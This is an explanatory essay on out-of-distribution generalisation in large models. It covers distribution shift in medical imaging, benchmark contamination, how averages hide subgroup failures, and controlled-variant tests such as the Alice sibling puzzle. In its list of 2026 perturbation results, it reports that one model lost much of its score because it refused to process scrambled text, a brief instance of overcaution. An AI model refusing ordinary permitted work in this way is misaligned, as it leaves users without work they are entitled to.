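# Out-of-distribution generalisation in large multi-task models: why strong benchmark averages can coexist with failures on novel inputs

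## What counts as a novel input for a model trained on many tasks?

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a model's ability to perform its task on data that differ from its training data. The usual test gives little information about this ability. Developers set aside a random part of their examples, train the model on the rest and score it on the part they held back. Both parts come from the same pool, so a good score is evidence of how the model will perform on further examples from that pool, but much weaker evidence of how it will perform on other data.

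A multi-task model is a single model that does many kinds of work. A large language model, for example, translates, writes computer code and answers medical questions with the same set of learned numbers. Developers compare such models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test items with a rule for scoring the answers, and usually report the average score. These averages can rise quickly. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) notes that scores on GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 in less than a year. The review also describes many models that had excellent scores when the training and test items came from a random split of the same dataset, but failed on other genres of text, longer sequences or slightly different wordings of the same problem.

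Calling such a case a failure on *novel* input requires knowing what was in the model's training data. This is fairly easy for a small model trained on one task, so we start there.

### A model moves to another hospital

Suppose a hospital trains a model to spot pneumonia on chest X-rays. Each training example pairs an X-ray, x, with a diagnosis, y. The hospital's distribution, P, gives the probability of each such pair occurring there, which depends on its patients, its scanners and who writes the diagnoses. Testing the model on new patients from the same hospital is in-distribution testing, because the test pairs also come from P. Testing it at a second hospital with a different distribution, Q, is out-of-distribution (OOD) testing.

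*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines test data as in-distribution when the training and test distributions are equal, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Taken literally, this makes almost every real use of a model out-of-distribution, since no two hospitals are statistically identical, and neither are two years at the same hospital. The label is informative only with a description of how the test distribution differs from the training distribution.

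In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They scored models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it (0.5 is guessing). A model trained at Mount Sinai Hospital reached 0.802 on new Mount Sinai patients and 0.717 on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It reached 0.756 on X-rays from Indiana, a drop small enough to be chance, though Indiana supplied only 39 X-rays with pneumonia. A model can therefore perform worse at another hospital, but the drop is not always measurable.

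### Average risk belongs to a model and a distribution together

Let L(f(x), y) be the loss, a penalty for the answer that model f gives on film x when the truth is y. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average risk of the model is its expected loss under a distribution:

R(f, P) = E[L(f(x), y)], where the pair (x, y) comes from P.

With the simple loss, the risk is the error rate. Nobody can compute it directly, because nobody has all of P. A test score uses a finite sample to estimate the risk under the distribution that sample came from. Replacing P with Q in the formula changes the risk, even though f stays the same.

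Some invented error rates make this concrete. Say the model misses 20% of films with pneumonia and raises a false alarm on 5% of clear films, at both hospitals. Zech and colleagues found pneumonia on 34.2% of Mount Sinai's films and on 1.2% of NIH's. With those proportions:

- First hospital: 0.342 × 20% + 0.658 × 5% = 10.1% errors.
- Second hospital: 0.012 × 20% + 0.988 × 5% = 5.2% errors.

Although the halved risk makes the model look better after the move, its alarms are much less reliable. At the first hospital 89% of them are correct, but at the second only 16% are, because nearly all the films there are clear and even a small false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct ones. A doctor at the second hospital would soon ignore them. An average can also hide differences within the new hospital's data, as *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious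 Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found with chest X-rays.

### Kinds of shift

A distribution over input-answer pairs splits into two factors, P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x), where P(x) describes which inputs occur and P(y | x) is the rule that connects an input to its answer. Much of the field's vocabulary is based on which factor has changed.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but the rule relating inputs to labels stays the same: Q(x) ≠ P(x), while Q(y | x) = P(y | x). The second hospital has a newer scanner or older patients, but a given film still indicates the same diagnosis. This shift would not harm a model that had learned the rule perfectly, but real models learn it only where they have data. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that nothing guarantees their performance on kinds of variation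 missing from training.

*Subpopulation shift* is a change in the proportions of subgroups that all occurred in training. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, represents a distribution as a weighted mixture of subgroups, P = Σ q(d) P(d), where P(d) is the distribution within subgroup d and q(d) is its share. Under subpopulation shift only the shares change, for example if the second hospital sees far more emergency patients. The risk is then a weighted average of the subgroups' risks, as in the calculation above, where the subgroups were the sick and the well. If the test consists entirely of subgroups absent from training, such as a hospital that supplied no films, the problem is usually called *domain generalisation*. Koh and colleagues note that some cases fit neither description, such as a subgroup that appeared only rarely in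 the training data.

In *concept shift*, the rule relating inputs to labels changes, so Q(y | x) ≠ P(y | x). Radiologists at the second hospital might record pneumonia on the same film that those at the first would label "clear". Castro and colleagues call this annotation shift and see no clear remedy other than relabelling or recalibrating the data. Training on more films from the first hospital would only reinforce that hospital's rule.

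These categories overlap somewhat. If pneumonia is rarer at the second hospital, an ambiguous shadow on a film is less likely to be pneumonia there, so P(y | x) has changed even though the definition of the disease hasn't. Castro and colleagues therefore treat prevalence shift as a separate category. In practice, moving a model to a new site also tends to bring several shifts at once. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports that all five shift types in Castro's scheme were relevant when a breast-imaging model was tested outside Duke University. At Emory University the patients were younger, and 27 of 103 cases were malignant. In another outside dataset, 447 of 449 were. Such differences make it hard to attribute a drop in performance to one cause.

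Two further kinds of novelty matter more for large models than for the X-ray model. One is a *new combination of known parts*. Suppose the training films include adults with and without pneumonia but only healthy children, and the model is then given a film of a child with pneumonia. The training data included both children and pneumonia, but never together. Hupkes and colleagues define compositional generalisation as systematically recombining previously learned elements to handle inputs built from them. No dataset can cover all the combinations, because ten attributes with ten possible values each already give ten billion.

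The other is a *new task*, such as asking the X-ray model to estimate the patient's age. A classifier with fixed outputs cannot attempt this, but a model that takes written instructions can, because the request is part of its input. This also makes it harder to distinguish a new task from a new input. "Explain this film to the patient" could be a new task, or it could be an old task, explanation, applied to a new subject. Hupkes and colleagues note that researchers use the word "task" liberally, for anything from translation to the correct handling of a word such as "any".

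### Why novelty is hard to establish for models trained on the web

All of these definitions compare a test with a training set. For the X-ray model, somebody can look up which hospitals supplied the films. For a language model trained on much of the public web, outsiders usually cannot check the training data, because most developers do not publish it. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of made-up words, which psychologists use to test children's grasp of grammar. One could give a language model the same test, but without its training data nobody can tell whether the words were new to it.

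Test items or their answers can also end up in the training data, which is called test-set leakage or contamination. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software bugs from public code repositories, was for some time a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 spent up to 15 turns trying to extract memorised material from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem text. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID. The test doesn't show how much of each model's score came from memory, but OpenAI considered the problem serious enough to stop reporting the benchmark.

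Exact copies of test items in the training data are easier to identify than reworded ones. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for items that differ from a test item in wording but teach its solution. They checked a 1% sample of the early training data and all of the later data, and found at least one such item for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Commonly used filters look mostly for shared strings of text, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

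A second experiment in the same paper further complicates the idea of a clean test. The team trained Olmo 3 further on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half, and by about as much on the other half, which the model had not seen in any form. Even when the reworded items made up only about 4 in 10,000 training items, the paper's estimate of the rate in real training data, accuracy on the unseen half rose by 10 to 11 points. Accuracy on a related benchmark did not improve, but this is a weak control because Olmo 3 scored near chance on it. An item with no duplicate in the training data can evidently still be partly familiar, because the model has trained on other items from the same benchmark.

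Findings like this support the view that "out of distribution" is a matter of degree rather than a fixed category. The essay *Does "generalization" generalize?* argues that generalisation lies on a continuous spectrum, and that performance depends on how far a request is from the training data and how hard the developers have optimised for similar requests. On this account, developers need only a description of a benchmark to make training data that resemble it, so even "live" benchmarks with regularly refreshed items become less useful as tests of generalisation unless the items keep drifting unpredictably.

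Novelty does seem to be a matter of degree, but nobody has a good way to measure it. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained the model on the texts that a standard similarity measure ranked closest to MuSR items, excluding true duplicates, accuracy barely changed. The measure did not capture what made the siblings useful. It seems better to keep the term OOD and state what differs in each case, as one can when the data come from a new hospital.

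For large models, researchers fall back on tests that make *some* difference certain:

- Items written after the end of training cannot be in the data verbatim. They can still repeat an old idea, much as this year's exam resembles last year's.
- Controlled variants start from a known problem and change one thing, such as the names or the numbers. The experimenter then knows the exact difference between two versions without having to see the training data.
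- Private test sets stay unpublished, which lowers the chance of leakage. They are expensive to write, and outsiders have trouble checking their quality.

Some researchers go further and write whole tasks around unfamiliar rules. However, models sometimes fail new items because the items themselves are faulty. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after an audit judged about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks broken, for example because hidden tests required details that the instructions never mentioned.

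### Novel, difficult and rare are different things

People often call the uneven abilities of AI models a "jagged frontier", a phrase from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a field experiment by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues on how AI affects professionals' work. It appeared as a working paper in September 2023 and in *Organization Science* in March 2026 (Harvard Business School, *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work*, 2026). Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the study, explains in *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing) that AI does some work very well and other work very badly, in ways that do not match human intuitions about difficulty. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner gives the example of an AI shopkeeper tested at Anthropic that sometimes gave customers an invented payment address, so it could not receive their money.

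*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines jaggedness in terms of what people find difficult, and measures it. On the problems of a 2025 mathematics competition, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the average of expert humans. On a set of visual puzzles it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, which is 1.02 standard deviations below. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75% on the same puzzles, above the human average. Neither comparison measures novelty, because a competition problem that is hard for nearly everyone may closely resemble thousands of older ones in the training data, while a puzzle that most adults find easy may resemble nothing there.

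A task's difficulty for people also does not establish how novel it is for a model. Mollick describes a study in which GPT-4.1, with the right prompts and supporting software, reproduced and updated twelve Cochrane reviews, which are exhaustive surveys of medical evidence, in two days. The same work would take people about twelve work-years. It was hard and at least partly new, since updating a review means dealing with studies that the earlier version did not include. The system was held back by missing access rather than unfamiliar material. It could not open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data, both of which any office worker can do.

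An input can be rare without being novel, because rarity concerns only how often something occurs. If a lung disease shows up on one film in ten thousand, both in training and at the hospital that uses the model, its films are rare but in-distribution. Conversely, a routine film from a new scanner may be the most common input at a second hospital and easy for any radiologist, yet new to the model. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys how models handle knowledge that seldom appears in training text. It cites a study in which open-source models failed to identify about 60% of patients' rare diseases even with the relevant symptoms in the prompt. The survey treats low frequency as only one condition for this kind of failure. For example, models have trouble with sentences that switch between two languages, even when they handle each language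 well on its own, because the combination is scarce.

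## How can a high average score hide a failure?

A disease that shows up on one film in ten thousand barely affects a model's average score, whether the model always spots it or never does. The same goes for any small part of a test. Suppose every item in a benchmark belongs to exactly one subgroup. Let w(g) be subgroup g's share of the items and a(g) the model's accuracy on them. The aggregate score A is then a weighted sum:

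A = Σ w(g) a(g), where the shares w(g) add up to 1.

If a model goes from answering every item in subgroup g correctly to answering none correctly, its average score A falls by exactly w(g), the subgroup's share of the items. Failing a subgroup with 2% of the items therefore lowers A by at most two points.

Suppose 98% of a benchmark's questions are in English and 2% are in Amharic, and a model answers 97% of the English questions correctly but only 10% of the Amharic ones. Its score is 0.98 × 97% + 0.02 × 10% = 95.3%. If a clinic with many Ethiopian patients adopts the model, and a fifth of the clinic's questions are in Amharic, the model's score there is 0.80 × 97% + 0.20 × 10% = 79.6%. The benchmark score was accurate for the benchmark's mix of questions, but the clinic has a larger share of questions in Amharic.

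How bad could a subgroup be, if all we know is the average? The worst case puts all of the model's errors in that one subgroup, which gives a lower limit:

a(g) ≥ 1 − (1 − A) / w(g).

If a model averages 95% accuracy across all test items, its accuracy could be as low as 75% on a subgroup that makes up a fifth of the items, 50% on one that makes up a tenth, and zero on one that makes up 5% or less.

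Because of the same arithmetic, a developer can raise the average more by slightly improving a strong language than by fixing a weak one. In the example, raising English accuracy from 97% to 99% adds 1.96 points to the score, while raising Amharic accuracy from 10% to 100% adds only 1.8. Badhe and colleagues describe a similar pattern in language models, where greater scale tends to help most with facts and phrasings that are common in the training text.

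Very different models can also have the same average. If a test has 100 subgroups of equal size, an "even" model might score 95% on each, while a "patchy" model scores 100% on 95 of them and 0% on the other five. Both average 95%, and someone whose questions range over all 100 subgroups will see the same number of errors from either. Someone who works entirely within one of the five bad subgroups will get only errors from the patchy model. If the five were known in advance, though, the patchy model would be the better choice, because it would make no errors on the other 95. Worst-group accuracy (95% against 0%) and conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst fraction of cases, distinguish the two models.

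### Averaging by item or by task

The weights in a benchmark average are partly a choice. Averaging over all questions, often called the micro average, gives each question equal weight, so tasks with more questions count for more. Averaging the task scores, often called the macro average, gives each task equal weight.

Averaging by question rather than by task can reverse a ranking. Take a benchmark with two tasks, 900 questions on law and 100 on medicine. Model A scores 90% on law and 50% on medicine, and model B scores 85% and 80%. Model A leads by 86.0% to 84.5% if every question counts equally, but model B leads by 82.5% to 70.0% if both tasks count equally. Both averages are valid. The first is the expected score on a randomly chosen question, and the second is the expected score on a randomly chosen task.

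*The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) splits a test of high-school US history into five topics. When every question counts equally, Google's Gemma 3 27B beats the smaller Gemma 3 12B by 91.2% to 88.2%. When each topic counts equally instead, the smaller model leads by 89.0% to 88.8%. This reversal is fragile because it depends on a topic with 3.9% of the questions, where the smaller model scored 100% and the larger one 87.5%, apparently a difference of one question in eight. Equal weighting makes results on small tasks more visible, but it also magnifies the noise in them.

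The choice of average often matters little. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark of 100 genomics tasks in 13 categories, ranked 40 models both ways and found a rank correlation of 0.988, where 1 would mean an identical order. In *TaxoBench* (2026), which tests how well research agents find the papers that experts selected for a survey, OpenAI's o3 found 20.9% of the papers by one average and 22.1% by the other, and the order of the seven agents didn't change. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), which compares search systems, publishes both averages but bases its main results on equal weights for its component benchmarks, so that the ones with the most tasks don't dominate.

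### Hidden subgroups in medical images

Changing the weights helps only if somebody knows what the subgroups are. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) is an early and detailed account of *hidden stratification*, in which a dataset contains unrecognised subsets that affect how well a model works. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers both solid and subsolid tumours, so a test that records only the broad label produces one score for all of them.

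The team began with CIFAR-100, a dataset of 60,000 small photographs in 20 broad classes, each divided into five equally common narrow classes. They trained an image classifier on the broad classes only, then measured its accuracy within each narrow one. Accuracy on the worst narrow class could be more than 30 points below accuracy on the broad class as a whole. When the team shuffled the narrow labels at random, the variance between groups fell by 66% on average, so chance was not the main reason for the differences. In a further experiment, they removed three quarters of the dolphin photographs from the training data. Accuracy on marine mammals fell only from 69% to 65%, but accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%.

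They found the same effect in hospital data. A model that detects hip fractures on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital had an AUC of 0.994 and caught 98.1% of 643 fractures. A radiologist then sorted the fractures by type, which showed that the model had caught 91.1% of cervical fractures, which are breaks in the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% of fractures that were subtle on the film. These rates are still high, but cervical fractures made up only 13% of the cases and about seven of the model's twelve or so misses.

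Their most worrying case concerns pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest. The model was trained on CXR-14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays. This time a radiologist identified the subgroups afterwards, by looking through the model's errors and noticing that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. (AUC measures ranking rather than accuracy, so the overall figure need not equal the weighted sum described above.) The model's positive predictions were correct 90% of the time with a drain and 60% without.

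In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a chest drain, the treatment for the condition, so patients who had already been treated dominated the score. These patients are at almost no further risk from the condition, while an untreated pneumothorax can kill. An average that counts every X-ray equally therefore gives most of the weight among pneumothorax cases to those where the model is least useful.

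The team tested whether software could find such subsets without a radiologist by grouping films by similarity (clustering), using the model's own internal features. For pneumothorax, this partly separated the cases with drains from those without. Drains were present in 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the same method failed to separate the subsets that the radiologist had identified.

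Better labels may prevent the problem. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (2021), Seah, Tang and colleagues, including Oakden-Rayner, tested a commercial system trained to recognise 124 findings, including chest drains. On 2,557 chest X-ray studies, the system's AUC for ordinary pneumothorax was 0.981, and it was not meaningfully worse in any of the four subgroups tested, including patients without a drain. The team had decided beforehand that a drop of more than 0.05 would matter. The largest drop came in patients who were not upright, the only subgroup that was not among the labelled findings. That fits the idea that labelling helps, although a pneumothorax is also harder to see in such patients. The evidence is also limited because the test data came from the same population as the training data, only 65 of the ordinary cases had no drain,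 and the lead author gave a contact address at the company that sells the system.

*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* lists evaluation on subsets as an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. But developers can only report results for subsets that somebody recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that performance can also degrade because of properties of the image signal that never enter the clinical record. Clustering may miss these properties too, since developers train networks to ignore this kind of variation. OODSelect, the method of Salaudeen and colleagues, is another attempt to find troublesome subsets automatically.

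### Can one number measure unevenness?

Uzunoğlu and colleagues had the same concern about language models. They created HARMONY, a single number to print next to a benchmark score, meant to indicate whether the score represents the benchmark's different parts.

The calculation starts from the subdomain shares w(g), the accuracies a(g) and the average A. It first gives each subdomain a closeness score, which is 1 if its accuracy equals the average and falls towards 0 as the two move apart:

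K(g) = exp(−((a(g) − A) / b)²).

The bandwidth b determines how quickly closeness falls. It depends on how spread out the model's subdomain accuracies are, with a minimum of 0.02. The next step multiplies closeness by size and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p(g) = w(g) K(g) / Σ w(h) K(h), where the sum runs over all subdomains h.

HARMONY is the entropy of these values, divided by its maximum for k subdomains:

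HARMONY = −Σ p(g) log p(g) / log k.

Entropy is highest when the values are all equal, so HARMONY is 1 when the subdomains are the same size and equally close to the average. It approaches 0 when one subdomain holds nearly all the weight.

Most benchmarks aren't divided into subdomains, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues derived them from the models' behaviour. Two questions count as similar if a model assigns similar probabilities to possible words when answering them. A clustering algorithm then divides the questions into between 2 and 20 groups, choosing the number that separates them best. To check the similarity measure, the team wrote questions with two paraphrases each, plus two decoys that looked alike but had different answers. The measure identified 77.7% of the paraphrases and wrongly matched 2.1% of the decoys, compared with 54.1% and 21.1% for a standard text-similarity model.

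The main experiment covered 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models from the Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, Phi-3 and OLMo 2 families. These are open models from 2024 and 2025 with at most 70 billion parameters, so the results don't show how unevenly the frontier models of late 2026 perform. HARMONY varied widely between benchmarks and didn't rise reliably with model size. Larger models performed more evenly in the Gemma and OLMo families, but less evenly in the Qwen and Llama families.

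To test whether low HARMONY makes a score misleading, the team removed questions that were very similar to others, which mostly thins out the overrepresented subdomains. They removed between 5% and 50% of each benchmark, with larger cuts where HARMONY was low. Accuracy stayed about the same on benchmarks with high HARMONY, such as BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. It often shifted by a statistically significant amount on benchmarks with low HARMONY, such as PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. The larger cuts could by themselves explain the larger shifts, so the team repeated the experiment with the same percentage removed from every benchmark, at five levels from 10% to 50%, and found the same pattern.

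This is good evidence that some benchmark scores depend heavily on which kinds of question are most common. It is weaker evidence that the pruned benchmark gives the right score, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues present pruning as a diagnostic rather than a way to build benchmarks. For a hospital whose questions resemble the original PubMedQA, the original score may well be the better guide.

HARMONY also has limits as a warning sign. The even model above scores 1 and the patchy one scores 0.989, although the patchy model fails completely on five of the 100 subdomains. Its score stays high because HARMONY mostly reflects how many subdomains lie at a similar distance from the average, and the other 95 do. HARMONY can also be misleadingly low. If a benchmark has two subdomains, one with 98% of the items and the other with 2%, the score is only 0.14 even when a model is equally accurate on both.

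The paper's tables include a similar case, in which Qwen3-8B had a higher HARMONY on the subject where its scores varied more. On college biology, it scored between 80.4% and 91.9% on the three subdomains, and its HARMONY was 0.784. On college physics, it averaged 57.8%, with subdomain scores from 17.6% to 100%, but its HARMONY was 0.815. The likely reason is that the bandwidth b grows with the spread of a model's scores, so large differences count for less. Averaged over the five Qwen3 models, HARMONY was higher for biology than for physics, as expected. Still, a reader would learn more about Qwen3-8B's performance in physics from the seven subdomain scores. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend HARMONY as an addition to such breakdowns, and it seems best to use it only in that way.

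### When the average is the right number

One good reason to use averages is that they are more stable than scores on small subgroups. A score of 95% on 1,000 independent questions has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, while a score of 50% on a subgroup of 20 questions has one of about 11 points. A ranking of models by their worst small subgroup therefore partly reflects luck.

Averages also make models easy to compare, and the rankings often change little when the method changes. *FinTrace* (2026), a test of 13 models on long financial tasks, combines nine measures into one score. Leaving out any one measure, or changing how groups of measures were weighted, produced rankings that correlated at 0.974 or more with the original. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found one dominant component in the scores, which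 is consistent with some models being stronger in general. If so, an average over many tasks is a sensible way to measure that general strength.

For some users, the average is the number they need. If their inputs have the same mix as the benchmark and every error is equally serious, the average estimates the chance that the next answer will be correct, and a breakdown by subgroup wouldn't improve that estimate.

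Each of those conditions can fail. With the pneumothorax model, some errors were more serious than others. The mix of tasks in a benchmark can also differ from the mix a user needs. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) analysed LMArena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers, and found that model rankings differed substantially between categories of prompt. Even within cybersecurity, the ten models ranked quite differently on two tasks that both involve scoring software vulnerabilities, with some moving by as much as five places. Someone who needs a model for one particular job could therefore choose the wrong one from the overall ranking.

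Small gaps between average scores deserve particular suspicion. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) rescored five benchmarks using questions that do not unusually favour one family of models. Overall rankings stayed stable, but on four of the five, models within one percentage point of each other swapped places more often than random changes to the questions would explain. Developers can exploit small gaps because a model already near the top may need gains on only a few tasks to change its rank, according to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026). Ranking by average win rate, which is how often a model outscores other models, makes this harder because the model has to improve on more of the tasks.

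A user with a different mix of inputs can correct for the difference by reweighting the subgroup scores, as in the clinic example, if the benchmark reports them. But a kind of input that the benchmark leaves out has a weight of zero in the average and no score to reweight, so finding out how the model handles it requires new test items.

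## Do language models fail on variants of problems they can solve?

A controlled variant of a problem changes only an unimportant detail. If a model solves the original but fails the variant, missing knowledge or a difficult subject is unlikely to explain the failure. Language models from 2023 to 2025 often failed such tests badly. The best models of late 2026 fail them much less often, and mostly when the question includes a picture.

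### Alice's brothers and sisters

Alice has three brothers and two sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? If they all share the same parents, the answer is three, because Alice is his sister too.

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, turned this puzzle into a template in which Alice has N brothers and M sisters, neither number is above 7, and the answer is always M + 1. They made four versions with different numbers and gave each one to each model at least 30 times per wording of the instructions. Changing the numbers doesn't change the puzzle's structure or make it harder for a person, so a model that understands the puzzle should solve all four versions about equally often.

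GPT-4, in its June 2023 release, fell far short of this. Across 60 attempts per version, it was almost always right on one version and almost always wrong on another. This happened with all three wordings of the instructions, including one that asked the model to think carefully and one that allowed only a number as the answer. The pattern is not visible in GPT-4's average over the four versions, which was 48%. GPT-4o averaged 59% and Claude 3 Opus 51%. Most of the other conventional language models scored well below 40%, and some, such as Command R+ and Qwen1.5-72B, never gave a correct answer. Asking several times and taking the most common answer would not have helped, because on the versions with low scores the most common answer was wrong.

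Perhaps the models were stumbling over something simpler, such as reading the numbers or understanding what a sibling is. To check, the team kept the first sentence of the puzzle and replaced the question with an easier one:

- "How many brothers does Alice's sister have?" (N)
- "How many siblings does Alice have?" (N + M)
- "How many girls are there in total?" (M + 1)

Models that had failed badly on the original puzzle did well on all three questions, and the large swings between versions mostly disappeared. The question about girls is the most informative because it has the same answer as the original and also requires the model to count Alice, but does not require it to consider the family from her brother's point of view. The models could evidently handle the separate parts of the puzzle, but whether they combined them correctly depended on the numbers used.

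The puzzle became public in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a month later and solved nearly every version, including one with Bob in place of Alice. But it did badly on a closely related puzzle with both Alice and Bob, which was not yet public when the model came out. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original puzzle had leaked into the training data. They showed that leakage could produce this pattern by training Llama 3.1 8B, which had scored close to zero, on examples made from the template. After training, Llama scored close to 100% on most versions of the original and did well on the Bob version, but still failed the puzzle with both characters. This doesn't establish that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had trained on the puzzle, and a month is a short time for the puzzle to have reached its training data.

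The team also tested reasoning models, which are trained to write out long intermediate steps before answering. Since the original puzzle might have leaked by then, the team gave them three newer ones. One replaced siblings with male and female friends and added a sentence to rule out ambiguity. The other two were harder and involved extended families and circles of colleagues. Averaged over the three puzzles, most of the larger open reasoning models were right 30% to 60% of the time, while the largest conventional models stayed well below 20%. The reasoning models' accuracy still swung between versions.

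Models that score high on much harder mathematics can still score low on these problems. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, but 58.8% on the puzzle about friends. DS-R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, scored 94.3% on MATH-500 and 0.3% on the puzzle. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini did best, averaging above 70% with only slight variation between versions of the problem, although nobody outside OpenAI can rule out that the models were trained on these problems.

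The controls make this one of the more convincing demonstrations that a model can score high on a benchmark and still fail at something easy. But the evidence is narrow because all the puzzles are related, and Nezhurina and colleagues name this lack of variety as a key limitation. The 0.3% score seems to reflect a quirk of one model more than its general reasoning, since a version of Llama 70B also trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 53.7%.

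### Altered benchmarks from 2024 to 2026

Other researchers altered existing benchmarks instead of writing a new puzzle. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made templates from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and generated new problems from them. In the worst case, adding one clause that seemed relevant cut accuracy by 65%, according to the summary in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026). Nezhurina and colleagues found no conclusive sign of a breakdown in strong models on these templates, and noted that even GPT-4o and the small Llama 3 8B handled them well.

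On multiple-choice tests, a model may respond to the form of the options as well as their content. In *Stress Testing Generalization*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) changed the lengths of the answer options in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but not the questions. The score of Qwen 2.5 1.5B rose from 60 to 89 in one case and fell to 36 in another. The biases the researchers found included a preference for longer wrong answers. Qwen 2.5 1.5B has 1.5 billion parameters, which made it a very small model even in 2025.

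Tests of stronger models in 2026 gave mixed results:

- *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations, such as ciphers and reversed text, to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The average drop in accuracy was 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 47% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and 53% for Nemotron-7B, both small open models. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped by 52%, mostly because it refused to process the scrambled text.
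- *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) asked models to predict what short computer programs would do, first with the inputs from a public benchmark and then with ten new inputs for each of 684 programs. GPT-5.2 scored 99.1% on the original inputs and 19.5 points lower on the new ones. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better on the new ones.
- *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added typing errors to questions. GPT-5.4 in its "thinking" mode lost 14.7 percentage points on average. School mathematics suffered most, and yes-or-no questions about a passage suffered least.

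GPT-5.4 thus did well on ciphers and reversed text but poorly on typing errors, so a model can be robust to one kind of change and fragile to another. The paper on typing errors concludes that reasoning makes this fragility worse, since GPT-5.4's score fell more in thinking mode than in standard mode. That seems a strong conclusion to draw from two modes of one model and samples of 100 items. GPT-5.2's drop is harder to dismiss, because the programs were the same and only the inputs were new. Its near-perfect score on the published inputs and much lower score on fresh ones suggest that it had partly memorised the benchmark, though the new inputs might also have been harder for it in some way that Gemini 3 Pro could handle.

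### When the users change

Experimenters chose the changes in all of these tests, but real users change their requests in ways nobody planned. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. They used WildChat, a collection of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 between OpenAI's models and people who got free access in exchange for their data.

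The researchers sorted 479,000 English conversations by date, by type of user (how early people started using the service and how heavily they used it) and by place, across nine regions including California, Krasnodar Krai and Tokyo. They then made 192 settings, each pairing training data from one group with test prompts from another. One setting might use Tokyo for training and California for testing.

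The researchers trained three fairly small open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama3-8B, on each of 27 training sets to imitate the answers of OpenAI's models, producing 81 trained models. They compared each one with an "oracle", the same base model trained on data from the test group itself. In every setting both models answered the same 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

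The paper's headline figure, a "73% average loss", is the share of these head-to-head comparisons that the model with mismatched training data lost, not a 73% fall in accuracy. It doesn't measure how much worse the losing answers were. They could have been useless, or good but slightly less to the judge's taste.

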